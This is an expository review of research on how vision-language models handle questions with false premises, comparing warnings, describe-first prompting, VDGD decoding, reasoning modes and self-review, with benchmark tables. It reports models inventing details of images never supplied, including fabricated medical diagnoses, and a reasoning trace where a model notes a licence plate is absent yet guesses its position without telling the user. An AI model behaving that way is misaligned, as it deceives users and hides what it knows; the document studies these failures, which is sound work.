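Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, did include sound questions. They took multiple-choice questions about images from MMBench and made unanswerable versions by removing the correct option (820 questions), replacing all the options with unrelated ones (919), or pairing the question with an unrelated image (356). The last set is the closest to a false premise. The paper opens with an example of this kind, which pairs a question about where an artefact was dug up with a picture of Pikachu.

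The study compared three prompts. The first contained no warning. The second added an option saying that the image and question were irrelevant to each other or, in the other two sets of questions, "None of the above." The third added an instruction to give that answer if the image did not fit the question or all the options were wrong. The prompts for the answerable versions of the questions included the same added text.

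The main score, dual accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model answers the sound question correctly and rejects the unanswerable one. A pair counts only if the model does both each time the options are reordered. The table gives dual accuracy for five of the seven models on the set with unrelated images.

| Model | No warning | Extra option | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 39.3% | 31.7% |
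| CogVLM-17B | 0.0% | 19.4% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 29.8% | 37.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.4% | 50.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4V | 62.4% | 61.5% | 57.9% |

The same instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score by 19 points and lowered GPT-4V's by more than four. So a developer cannot assume a warning that helps one model will help another, or that a stronger model will benefit more.

A warning can make a model reject more unanswerable questions but get fewer answerable ones right. On questions about attributes from the set without correct options, the instruction raised CogVLM's rejection rate for unanswerable questions from 2% to 94%, but its accuracy on the answerable versions fell from 82% to 14%. GPT-4V had a milder version of the same problem on questions about where objects were. Its rejection rate for unanswerable questions rose from 16.1% to 74.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable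 ones fell from 45.2% to 19.4%, and its dual accuracy hardly moved, from 11.3% to 12.9%. Each of these groups seems to contain only 50 or 60 questions, but the changes are too large to be due to chance. Miyai and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to models treating ordinary questions as unsolvable, though accuracy can fall for other reasons.

The comparison between the option and the instruction is harder to interpret because the prompt with the extra option also told the model to answer directly with a letter. Miyai and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this request made models much worse at rejecting unanswerable questions, so it may partly explain why the option worked poorly with the LLaVA-NeXT models. They suggest instead that these models had seen few training questions whose right answer was "None of the above".

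All these models are now old, and few users will ask a question unrelated to their image, but the paired design has lasted better. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of how to make models abstain by adjusting their internal features, still uses the benchmark and its dual accuracy. It also uses UNK-VQA, whose unanswerable questions are closer to ordinary user mistakes because some replace a noun or change an attribute. In the multiple-choice version, "Unanswerable" is one of the options. This lets the model reject the question from the start, so the scores do not measure what it would do if a user simply asked about the cat.

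### Why a warning helps

When a user asks about the breed of a cat that isn't in the image, a model trained to be helpful will tend to name a breed anyway. Warnings most likely work because they make "There is no cat" an acceptable answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of instructions that conflict with the scene in the image, supports this explanation. Models often recognised the problem in their written reasoning but left it out of their answers, which the researchers tentatively attribute to training in obedience or safety. Giving the model a suitable persona in the system prompt helped, as did requiring it to ask a clarifying question. With that requirement, o3 and GPT-4o reached more than 94% accuracy. But a product that required a clarifying question on every request would also question users who had made no mistake.

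Telling a model that it may object can raise its catch rate without improving its ability to tell false premises from true ones. In signal detection theory, which describes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, this happens when the model needs less evidence to object. Suppose each question produces some amount of evidence, x, that the text and the image conflict, and the model objects when x is above a threshold, t. Let x follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for true premises and 2 for false ones. At t = 2.5, the model has a catch rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. If a warning lowers t to 1.5, the rates rise to 69% and 6.7%. If 5% of questions contain a false premise, the share of objections that are wrong rises from 28% to 65%.

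The model's evidence is no better after the warning than before. The usual measure of its quality is

d′ = z(c) − z(f),

where c is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. In this example d′ is 2 both times, although the gap between the two rates doubles from about 30 to 62 points. A wider gap can therefore come from a lower threshold alone. If d′ rises in a real test, the warning has probably also made the model compare the question with the image more effectively. The measure is only approximate, since real evidence may not follow a normal curve and low false-alarm rates are hard to estimate.

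### What a warning cannot repair

Warning the model that the question may be wrong doesn't help it see the image more accurately. A model that mistakes a curled-up dog for the cat mentioned in the question can follow every instruction in the prompt and still conclude that the question is correct. The warning may even cause a new error, because a model looking for mistakes may decide that a red cushion partly in shadow is brown.

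In ISEval, no model found more than about 58% of the planted errors, even when told to look for them. Poor vision is only one possible reason, since many of the errors were mathematical or verbal. In the published version of *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection helped models whose main weakness was language ability, which also suggests that the cause varies between models. Warnings plausibly follow the same pattern, helping models that see what contradicts the user's claim but fail to mention it.

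Warnings are worth testing separately on cluttered images. Without any warning, the models that Ma and colleagues tested in FPCO-Dialog corrected about 50% of false attributes when the image contained a single clear object, but only 34% when several objects overlapped. For false identities, the rate stayed between 55% and 58%. A warning that works on images of a single object may therefore be less effective when the user is wrong about an attribute, such as colour, of one object among many.

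### Testing a warning on a current model

None of the experiments on warnings measured both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate of a current model. The questions in FPCO-Dialog could help to fill that gap, because Ma and colleagues made each false question by changing only the description in a correct one. A developer could give a model both versions in separate conversations, using four prompts in turn: a neutral prompt, a caution alone, a caution with permission to correct, and the full warning with its list. Comparing each prompt with the one before would show the effect of the added text. The developer should choose the wording on one set of images and measure both rates on another, because the best of several prompts on a small test usually leads partly by luck.

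The test should also score false premises separately when they only help to locate something, as when a user asks about the colour of the cushion beside the cat and the image has no cat. A warned model will probably correct these too, and a sighted user who only wanted the colour may find the correction distracting. If a product serves mostly sighted users, the developer could limit the warning to mistakes that would change the answer.

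## Having the model describe the image before it answers

A warning instructs the model to compare the question with the image but doesn't specify how. With describe-first prompting, the model writes a description of the image, and its answer can then draw on that description as well as on the visual tokens. If the description mentions a dog on the sofa, a question about the cat on the sofa conflicts with text already in the model's context. The long MAD-Bench warning included an instruction similar to describe-first prompting.

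Some evidence suggests that models use a fact better once it is in words. In *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite questions about images so that a model could answer them from the text alone. Small open models answered the rewritten questions more accurately than the original questions with images, although they could describe the images fairly well when asked. These models are old. GPT-4 also presumably put the necessary facts into the questions, so the result suggests how much a correct description could help, and a model may gain less from its own description.

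### Four ways to obtain the description

1. In one reply: the prompt contains the image, the question and an instruction to describe the image and then answer.
2. In a separate request: the model receives the image without the question and describes it. A program then sends the image, the description and the question in a second request.
3. Aimed at the question: the first request asks only about the things that the question mentions, and the second passes the result on with the question.
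4. As a structured list: the model lists the objects, the attributes of each object and the relations between them, an arrangement called a scene graph. The model or a program then compares the question with the list.

The prompt for a structured list can include the user's question or leave it out. For the photo of the dog, the list might contain the objects (a dog, a sofa and a cushion), their colors (the dog is brown and the cushion is red) and their positions (the dog is on the sofa beside the cushion). A program can search such a list more easily than a paragraph. However, Ghosh and colleagues argue that methods built on scene graphs work well for real-world scenes but often struggle with charts and mathematical figures, which are hard to divide into objects.

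Suppose the user asks, "What breed is the cat on the sofa beside the red cushion?" If the description is requested separately, the program first sends the photo without the user's question and asks what it shows. The model might write, "A brown dog is curled up on a sofa, next to a red cushion." The program then sends the photo again with this description and the user's question. The sofa and cushion match, but the description mentions a dog instead of a cat. The model can now say that the animal is a dog and name its likely breed.

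In the one-reply version, the question is already in the prompt when the model starts to describe the photo. This may not change the description. But a curled-up dog with a hidden face is hard to identify, and the prompt's only name for the animal is "cat". The model might write, "A brown cat is curled up on a sofa, next to a red cushion," and answer that it looks like a Burmese. The answer then matches the description, but both are wrong because the animal is a dog.

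Having the model describe the image and answer in one reply only makes that reply longer, whereas a separate description needs a second request. But if the user asks several questions about the same photo, the program can reuse a description that the model wrote without seeing any of them.

### Whether the description should depend on the question

A false premise in the user's question cannot influence the description if the model writes it in a separate first request, with only the image and a general instruction. When the model is asked to describe the image and then answer in the same reply, the premise can still influence the description, because the model has already read the question.

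Wang and colleagues give an example of such contamination in a model's written reasoning. The image showed a newspaper, and the question asked where the magazine was. The model first called the object "a newspaper or a large magazine", which fairly expressed its uncertainty, but then treated it as the magazine and worked out its position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the question led the model to treat an uncertain match as support for the question's false premise. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and the text was reasoning rather than a requested description. However, a description written after the question could be influenced in the same way.

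If the prompt leaves out the question, the model can't choose the details that are relevant to it. It may describe the dog and the sofa but skip the cushion, or mention the cushion without its colour. A longer description will omit less, but it takes more time to generate and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. No description of reasonable length will cover everything a user might ask about a crowded street or a dense document.

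An untested option is to word the first request so that it covers the details in the user's question without repeating the claim. "Describe the cat on the sofa" carries the false premise into the description even if the program withholds the rest of the question. "Describe any animals, any cushions and their colours, and where each one is" covers the same details without claiming that there is a cat. It still hints that there are animals, but it doesn't name the wrong one. A language model that doesn't receive the image could turn each question into neutral topics of this kind.

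A developer can measure contamination by taking a set of false-premise questions and having the model describe each image twice, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. If the absent object appears in 12% of the descriptions written with the question and 2% of those written without it, the question accounts for about ten percentage points. The same test on true premises shows how many details the model omits when it doesn't know the question. Comparing the two figures shows whether contamination or omission is the larger problem for that model and those images.

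### Why "not mentioned" does not mean "absent"

If a description doesn't mention a cushion, the image may not contain one, or the model may have left it out. A program that treats every omission as a contradiction will therefore flag some true claims as false. If a description includes each true detail with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that it omits at least one of a question's four true premises is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

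How much an omission means depends on how likely the model was to mention the thing if it was there. Let s be the share of premises that are false and m the probability that a description includes a true detail. If the description never mentions anything that is absent, the share of unmentioned details that are really absent is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)).

Suppose the object a user mentions is absent from the image 5% of the time (s = 5%). When a sofa is present, the description might mention it 99% of the time (m = 99%) because it is so prominent, so about 84% of omissions would mean there was no sofa. For a small cushion in the background, m might be 50%, and only about 10% of omissions would mean there was no cushion.

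A description that contradicts the user's claim is better evidence against it than one that omits the claimed detail. If the user says the cushion is red, "The cushion is blue" contradicts the claim, provided there is only one cushion. If the user says a cat is on the sofa, "A dog is on the sofa" is weaker evidence against the claim, because a sofa has room for both. "The only animal is a dog" would rule out a cat, if correct. The first request should therefore ask how many of each relevant thing there are, as well as what they look like.

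If the description doesn't cover the user's claim, the model should look at the image again before it objects, so the second request must include the image. Without it, the model would have to either trust the claim or treat the omission as proof that the claim is false.

### Comparing the question with a caption

Using generated descriptions to detect false premises dates back to at least 2016. Ray and colleagues used one neural network to caption each image without access to the question. A second, small network took the caption and the question as input and predicted whether the question applied to the image. This second network had to be trained, so the method required more than prompting.

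Online workers looked at images paired with questions taken at random from a larger collection and marked whether each question applied to its image. This produced 10,793 pairs, of which 79% had a false premise. The researchers trained the small network on about two thirds of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was 74.5%, compared with 64.2% for a classifier that relied on signs of uncertainty in a question-answering model's output.

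In the detailed results, the network had a catch rate of 76.6% and a false-alarm rate of 27.6%. More than 91% of its objections were right in the test set, where most questions had a false premise. If only 5% of questions had a false premise, about 87% of its objections would be wrong at the same rates. Many of the false alarms probably occurred because a short caption cannot mention everything that a reasonable question might be about.

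The catch rate probably also overstates how well the method works. A question drawn at random often has nothing to do with the image, so the network could do well by detecting that the question and the caption were about different things. A version that averaged the words' numerical representations, and so ignored their order, was almost as accurate, at 74.1%. A user's mistake is usually smaller. If the question is about a cat on a sofa and the caption describes a dog on a sofa, a comparison of general topics could easily miss the difference. A current language model can compare the two texts far more precisely, but a detail in the question that the caption leaves out is still ambiguous.

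### Visual Description Grounded Decoding

Ghosh and colleagues' method, Visual Description Grounded Decoding (VDGD), combines a description of the image with a change in how the model chooses its words. A developer can use the description on its own.

The first part is ordinary prompting. The model describes the image in a separate request, and a program puts the description in front of the user's question. The image stays in the prompt.

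The second part changes decoding, the process by which the model chooses each token of its answer. The model first gives every possible next token a probability. VDGD keeps only the plausible tokens, those whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. It then replaces their probabilities with scores based on how well each token fits the earlier text.

The score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a candidate w, VDGD takes a distribution that puts all its weight on w and measures its divergence from the model's prediction at each position j in the prompt. This divergence equals −log pⱼ(w), where pⱼ(w) is the probability that the model gave w at that position. VDGD keeps the smallest value, reverses its sign and converts the scores back into probabilities. The result simplifies to

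new probability of w ∝ maxⱼ pⱼ(w).

A candidate therefore scores well if the model would have given it a high probability somewhere in the earlier text. Suppose the answer so far is "The animal is a", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%. If the model had given "dog" 90% and "cat" 5% at the point where the description says "dog", the new probabilities are about 95% for "dog" and 5% for "cat".

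When a question contains a false premise, it matters which earlier text the comparison includes. Ghosh and colleagues say the comparison is with the description, but their formula uses the whole prompt, which also contains the question. If the model gave "cat" a 20% probability at the point where the question says "cat", the formula would raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to about 18%.

The decoding step could also make the model less likely to correct the user. A description normally lists what is present, so the model assigns "no" a lower probability than "a" when predicting the description's words. If both words are plausible after "There is", VDGD may lead the model to write "There is a" even when it would otherwise have denied that there was a cat. This follows from the formula, but the experiments do not test it.

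The experiments used eight models, the newest from 2024, on benchmarks that mostly require reasoning or outside knowledge. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. For Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the eight, VDGD raised the average grade from 2.39 to 2.91 on university-level questions (MMMU) and from 2.97 to 3.59 on mathematical questions with images (MathVista). It also did better than the seven other methods tested.

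When Ghosh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, performance fell without the decoding step, so the published gains overstate what the description achieves alone. Performance also fell when the model received the description without the image, which is another reason to send the image again. Using a better model to write the description helped considerably, and smaller ones gave competitive results with less compute. Describe-first prompting can therefore help with poor vision if a model with better vision writes the description. If the same model writes the description and answers the question, it is likely to repeat its mistakes, such as identifying a dog as a cat.

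Ghosh and colleagues found that wrong descriptions could lead VDGD to wrong answers. They also found that models made more mistakes describing charts and mathematical figures than everyday scenes, so relying on a description is riskier when checking a claim about a chart than when checking a claim about a photo.

Most developers who use a commercial model could adopt only the first part of VDGD, because the second requires the model's probabilities at every position in the prompt and control over how it picks each token.

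### Inspection prompts on misleading photographs

A more recent experiment, *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), tested a prompt alone on models from 2025 and 2026. Its 904 photographs show real scenes that look like something else. In one, a mug full of milk seems to be upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. Asked to put a straw in the mug, a model planned to turn it over first, which would have spilled the milk.

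The resulting benchmark, MSIBench, has true-or-false questions, open-ended questions and 107 tasks that call for a plan of action. The researchers prompted the model to inspect the visual evidence carefully, work out how the relevant objects relate to one another, reason about their real physical state, and then answer. The first two steps resemble a targeted description. The overall figures below are averages across the three task types.

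| Model | Overall, without prompt | Overall, with prompt | Open-ended, without prompt | Open-ended, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.6% | 81.6% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.6% | 64.4% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.4% | 47.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.5% | 42.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 33.0% | 37.4% | 31.4% | 30.4% |

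The prompt helped GPT-5.5 the most, and it helped more than a higher reasoning setting did on its own. The three small open models gained little overall, and two of them did slightly worse on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that the prompt's effect depends on how well the model can already perceive and reason.

An analysis of errors by another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, supports the same conclusion. In 46% of its wrong answers, it had picked out the wrong evidence or overlooked relevant evidence. In one photo, a model missed a cat in the background and mistook its ear for part of the cat in front. If asked to describe the photo, the same model might mention only one cat.

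The gains may be smaller on other images, because Yang, Xiong and colleagues designed the prompt after studying the models' failures on MSIBench and then tested it on the same benchmark. The prompt also asks the model to reason as well as inspect the image, and they tested it only as a whole, so their results don't show how much the inspection contributed.

MSIBench mostly tests misleading images rather than misleading users. However, half of its true-or-false and open-ended questions come closer to testing a false premise, because they begin with a description of the illusion that can steer a model towards the mistaken reading. Without the inspection prompt, this description lowered the open models' average accuracy by about 3.5 points on both kinds of question. The commercial models lost about two points on true-or-false questions and gained about one on open-ended ones. The results for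 the inspection prompt combine questions with and without the description, so they don't show whether inspection protects a model from a misleading description. They also give accuracy rather than catch and false-alarm rates.

### Describing an image that was never supplied

All these methods assume that the description reports what is in the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when there is no image. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions that need an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The questions cover 20 subjects, from medical scans to handwriting and satellite views. The researchers sent each question without an image.

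The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, they answered over 60% of the questions as if they could see an image, without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any doubt. The researchers call this a mirage. With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with convincing anatomical detail.

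The researchers then added the kind of instruction often used in tests of these models, telling the model that it was a helpful vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages for 90–100% of the questions. Like a describe-first prompt, the instruction was meant to tie answers to the image, but it also implied that there was an image. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one also raised the rates sharply.

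The scoring may slightly overstate the mirage rates. GPT-5 counted every reply as a mirage unless the reply mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, so a confident general answer that described nothing would have counted too. The examples still suggest that models often invented image details.

In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and then give a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, brain scans and skin moles. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment were among the most frequent diagnoses. Describing first did not stop the model from inventing findings, and a second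 request containing only the description could not have revealed that they were invented.

Phantom-0 does not measure how often models invent details when they do have the image. The researchers say they are not claiming that models never use images, and images can matter a great deal. When Singla and colleagues withheld the images from six open models, accuracy on their easiest questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. Phantom-0 does show that fluent, specific and confident wording is no sign that a description came from the image. A model may write "a red cushion with a frayed corner" because the image shows one or because such details often appear in descriptions of sofas.

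A higher score on an ordinary benchmark also doesn't show that a describe-first prompt improved the model's use of the image, since the prompt could have improved its reasoning instead. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six widely used benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for some of this, because most of the questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no.

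A program can rule out the simplest failure by checking that an image is attached before it asks for a description. Detecting an invented description is harder when the image is there. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's output with and without the image, because output that barely changes cannot depend on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares the two replies to label probable mirages, but treats the label as indirect evidence, since a reply written with the image does not show whether the model used it.

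For the question about the cat, the comparison works best on a description the model wrote after reading the question. The program requests the same description again without the photo. If both versions mention a cat, the word may have come from the question. But both versions may also mention the red cushion, which the question names and the photo does contain. The program should therefore have the model check a matching detail again rather than treat it as an error.

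## Longer reasoning and second looks by the same model

Describe-first prompting tells the model what to write before it answers. A developer can instead leave the steps to the model by switching on its reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem in writing before it replies, or by asking afterwards whether it is sure. In the most direct comparison, reasoning made models worse at catching false premises. Accuracy also usually fell when researchers asked models to review their own answers, although both methods seem suited to a model that has the evidence but fails to use it.

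### Four questions about each photo

The comparison comes from PVFH-Bench, which Wang and colleagues built from 258 everyday photographs in the COCO collection. For each photo, Qwen3.5-Plus chose an object that is clearly there and a confusable absent object. The benchmark also names an ordinary absent object, which need not resemble anything in the photo. Each photo then comes with four questions, as in this example of a man holding a newspaper:

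- Present object, asked directly: "Is the newspaper in the image?"
- Confusable absent object, asked directly: "Is the magazine in the image?"
- Ordinary absent object, embedded: "Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"
- Confusable absent object, embedded: "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"

All the embedded questions ask about position or relative size. A reply counts as correct if it says the object is absent or declines to choose for that reason, so the score is close to a catch rate.

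Average accuracy on the four questions, in the order above, was 97.36%, 77.78%, 72.76% and 43.51%. These averages cover 15 sets of results from ten models, because five models appear both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the averages for the ten models work out to 97.2%, 76.0%, 71.9% and 45.2%. Scores on the last question ranged from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

### What reasoning changed

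The table averages the published scores of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways.

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Present object, asked directly | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Confusable absent object, asked directly | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary absent object, embedded | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Confusable absent object, embedded | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning barely changed accuracy on the direct questions, so it did not make the models worse at telling a newspaper from a magazine. But all five models did worse on the last question, which assumed there was a magazine, with losses ranging from 14 points (Qwen3-VL-32B) to 38 points (Qwen3.5-Plus). Reasoning was less consistently harmful on ordinary absent objects, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 81.4% to 87.2%. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models were trained separately, so other differences in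 training may have contributed.

As mentioned earlier, more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on these embedded claims fell on photos where the same model had answered the direct question correctly. The accuracies alone nearly guarantee this. The five models got 59.8% of the embedded questions wrong but only 18.8% of the direct ones. Even if they had failed the embedded question on every photo where they failed the direct one, about 69% of the embedded errors would still have fallen on other photos. The figure is therefore reliable, but it reflects the gap in accuracy and isn't additional evidence for it.

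More reasoning did not solve the problem either. Neither of the two Seed models with adjustable reasoning levels improved steadily from the lowest level to the highest. False premises also tended to produce longer reasoning, so a long trace doesn't show that the model checked the question carefully.

*When Thinking Hurts*, a 2026 study of signals in reasoning traces, found that longer and less certain reasoning predicted invented content. Length scored 0.776, so a randomly chosen reply with invented content had a longer trace than a randomly chosen sound one about 78% of the time. A developer could use length to decide which replies to check, but it is too weak a signal to justify rejecting them, and hard questions presumably lengthen the reasoning too.

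### Two traces

Wang and colleagues published two reasoning traces, both from Qwen3.5-Plus, for the newspaper and licence-plate cases mentioned earlier. The model makes a different kind of mistake in each.

In the newspaper case, the model first restates the question as a request for the magazine's location. It hedges about what the object is, then works out that the paper is on a person's lap, in the lower half of the image, and gives that as the magazine's position. It never tries to determine whether the paper is a magazine.

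In the licence-plate case, the trace shows how the model went from noting that there was no plate to giving a position for one. The model wrote, "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question." It then considered what the user might have mistaken for a plate. A "For Rent" sign would make the answer "right", and a sign reading "Chapman Court" would make it "left". The model's reply included none of this reasoning.

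The first kind of failure was more common. Another model classified the errors on photos where the tested model had answered the direct question correctly. Most often, the tested model reasoned that the real object was evidence for the absent one, rather than simply assuming the absent object existed.

Some of the drop on confusable objects may be accommodation, since "the magazine" can still be understood to mean the newspaper. Even so, the licence-plate reply is at fault, because the model had two candidates for what the user meant and picked one without telling the user that it was guessing.

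### The missing stopping rule

Both traces lack a stopping rule, an instruction to stop looking for an answer once the model finds that the object in question is absent. In the licence-plate case, the model had already done the necessary check, but nothing made it act on the result. In the newspaper case, a stopping rule would not have been enough, because the model never concluded that the object was absent. The model also needs to decide whether the object is present before it works out anything else about it.

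A developer could write both requirements into the prompt:

1. For each thing that the question mentions, decide whether it is in the image, is not in the image or is too unclear to tell.
2. If it is not in the image, say so in the reply and do not work out its position, colour or other details. If it is clear which real object the user means, answer about that object under its right name.
3. If it is too unclear to tell, say so in the reply.
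4. Otherwise, answer the question.

This wording is an example and has not been tested. Unlike a general request to think step by step, it specifies what the first step must address and what the model should do after each result. It also requires the model to state its verdict in the reply, since a verdict left in the reasoning does not help the user. Asking the model about each premise in a separate question would enforce the first step more firmly.

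In *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models frequently noticed an error while reasoning but left it out of the reply. The benchmark tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed inputs, including questions that contradict the image and questions with part of the image missing. On average, the models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time. GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting pointed out 31.7% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning 40.2%, while three Qwen3-VL models without a reasoning mode pointed out between 53.3% and 60.0%. These models differ in much besides reasoning, so the comparison shows only that a reasoning mode does not guarantee that a model will object. The benchmark also has no inputs without flaws, so it cannot show whether the Qwen models object too readily.

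Giving a model the option to say it cannot tell does not always help. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model received a blank grey image and a multiple-choice question that included the correct answer, "Cannot determine from the image". The model still reasoned about a cave entrance that appeared to lie below some trees, without checking at any step whether the image showed anything.

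### What PVFH-Bench leaves open

The embedded questions all demand a choice, such as left or right, which may put more pressure on a model to answer than "What breed is the cat?" would. The images are everyday photographs, so the results may not carry over to charts, documents or medical scans. Wang and colleagues did not test a remedy, so their results don't show how much a stopping rule would help.

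A less obvious gap is that the test has no embedded questions about objects that are present, such as "Is the newspaper mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" A model that rejected every embedded question would score 100%. The test therefore can't rule out that reasoning made the models less willing to object in general, which would lower both catches and false alarms. The steady scores on direct questions show that the models could still tell the objects apart, but not how often they would have disputed a sound embedded question. Adding a fifth question, about the object that is present, would measure this with little extra work.

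The labels and marks look reliable. In a manual audit, 113 of 114 objects labeled absent were absent, and people agreed with the judge model on 95.5% of 200 replies. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave most models similar scores but lowered Seed-2.0-Lite's score on embedded confusable objects from 68.6% to 54.3%. That model often corrected the user and then gave a position anyway, either for the real object or for the absent one. Wang and colleagues used the second judge only on replies written without reasoning, so the size of Seed-2.0-Lite's loss from reasoning is uncertain. Qwen3.5-Plus's 38-point loss is too large for such borderline cases to explain.

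### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning improves performance on many visual tasks. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, it raised every model's score at all three levels of difficulty. Without it, the open models scored close to chance, about 25%. In *RefBench-PRO* (2025), which tests whether models can find objects from descriptions, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.5 points when the description depended on relations between objects and by 1.0 point when it depended on common sense. Reasoning can also help a model recover from its own errors. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models did so at 2.3 to 2.7 times the rate of ordinary models on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning.

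Results are poorer when a task depends mainly on seeing. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, and all eight hallucinated more on five tests of perception. These were small models that are no longer current. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open models. Reasoning helped on some tasks, but average accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on judging volume and from 55.8% to 48.4% on questions about visible floors. The 1,024-token limit may have cut some of the reasoning short.

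A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model has to combine correct facts, whereas a false premise gives it a wrong fact at the start. Each later step can then be valid and still lead to a wrong reply. In the newspaper trace, the model reasoned soundly that a paper on someone's lap is in the lower half. The direct questions in PVFH-Bench fit this explanation because the model has to reason about whether the object exists. On those about confusable absent objects, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 74.0% to 83.0%.

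An experiment in *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that bad reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers put questions to five reasoning models and then asserted a wrong answer. For mathematical questions about figures, they took the cases where a model had given in, restored the reasoning it had written without the pressure, and had it answer again. The model returned to the right answer in 79.2% of these cases. A false premise in a user's question may corrupt the reasoning in the same way, though it puts less pressure on the model than an open assertion does.

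If so, reasoning should be safer once the model has recorded what it sees without reading the user's claim. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a study of conflicts between images and accompanying text, provides a little evidence for this. When the procedure began with a report on the image alone, the reasoning version of Qwen3 beat the ordinary version in several cases but remained sensitive to the text in others. The researchers conclude that reasoning does not by itself resolve such conflicts.

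### Asking for a second look

In self-review, the program responds to the model's answer with another message, such as "Are you sure?" or "Review your answer", and the model keeps or revises what it wrote. The image and the first answer normally stay in the context.

In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested this on a task close to telling a dog from a cat. They asked the model to name the object in a marked region of a crowded scene, in effect choosing among 150 categories, and then tried three kinds of follow-up. The general review asked the model to "carefully review and refine" its answer. In the yes-or-no check, the same model saw the region cropped or marked and judged whether the proposed name was right, and the program passed that judgment back. The perfect check told the model whether its answer was actually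 right, without revealing the correct name. The table gives accuracy on 100 images before and after three rounds.

| Model | First answer | General review | Yes-or-no check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9% | 28.5% | 39.3% | 51.6% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.4% | 50.5% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

General review made all four models worse, and GPT-4V, the strongest, lost the most. On a second set of images, general review lowered accuracy for three of the four. Yet all four improved when they were reliably told which answers were wrong. They could often then find a better name, so much of the difficulty lay in judging whether the first answer was right. The yes-or-no check helped because it reduced that judgement to a question about a small part of the image. However, it relied on regions that people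 had outlined in advance, which a user's question does not supply.

He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, tested four review prompts on three models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 70 of the 72 combinations. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the two models whose changes they broke down corrected fewer answers than they made wrong. Calculated from the published accuracies, a prompt to look for missed details left MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 with 12 fewer right answers out of 500 and InternLM-XComposer-2-7B with 78 fewer. Repeating the review did not help. MiniCPM's accuracy on questions about real-world photos fell from 61.7% to 48.5% after one review and was 42.6% after three.

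The worst prompt for two of the three models told them to "find problems with your answer". That prompt assumes the answer has problems, and a model that goes along with users' premises may go along with this one. Review can also lead a model to report objects that aren't in the image. He and colleagues describe a model that reviewed its answer about an image without a teapot, reasoned that the teapot might be behind the woman, and concluded that there was one.

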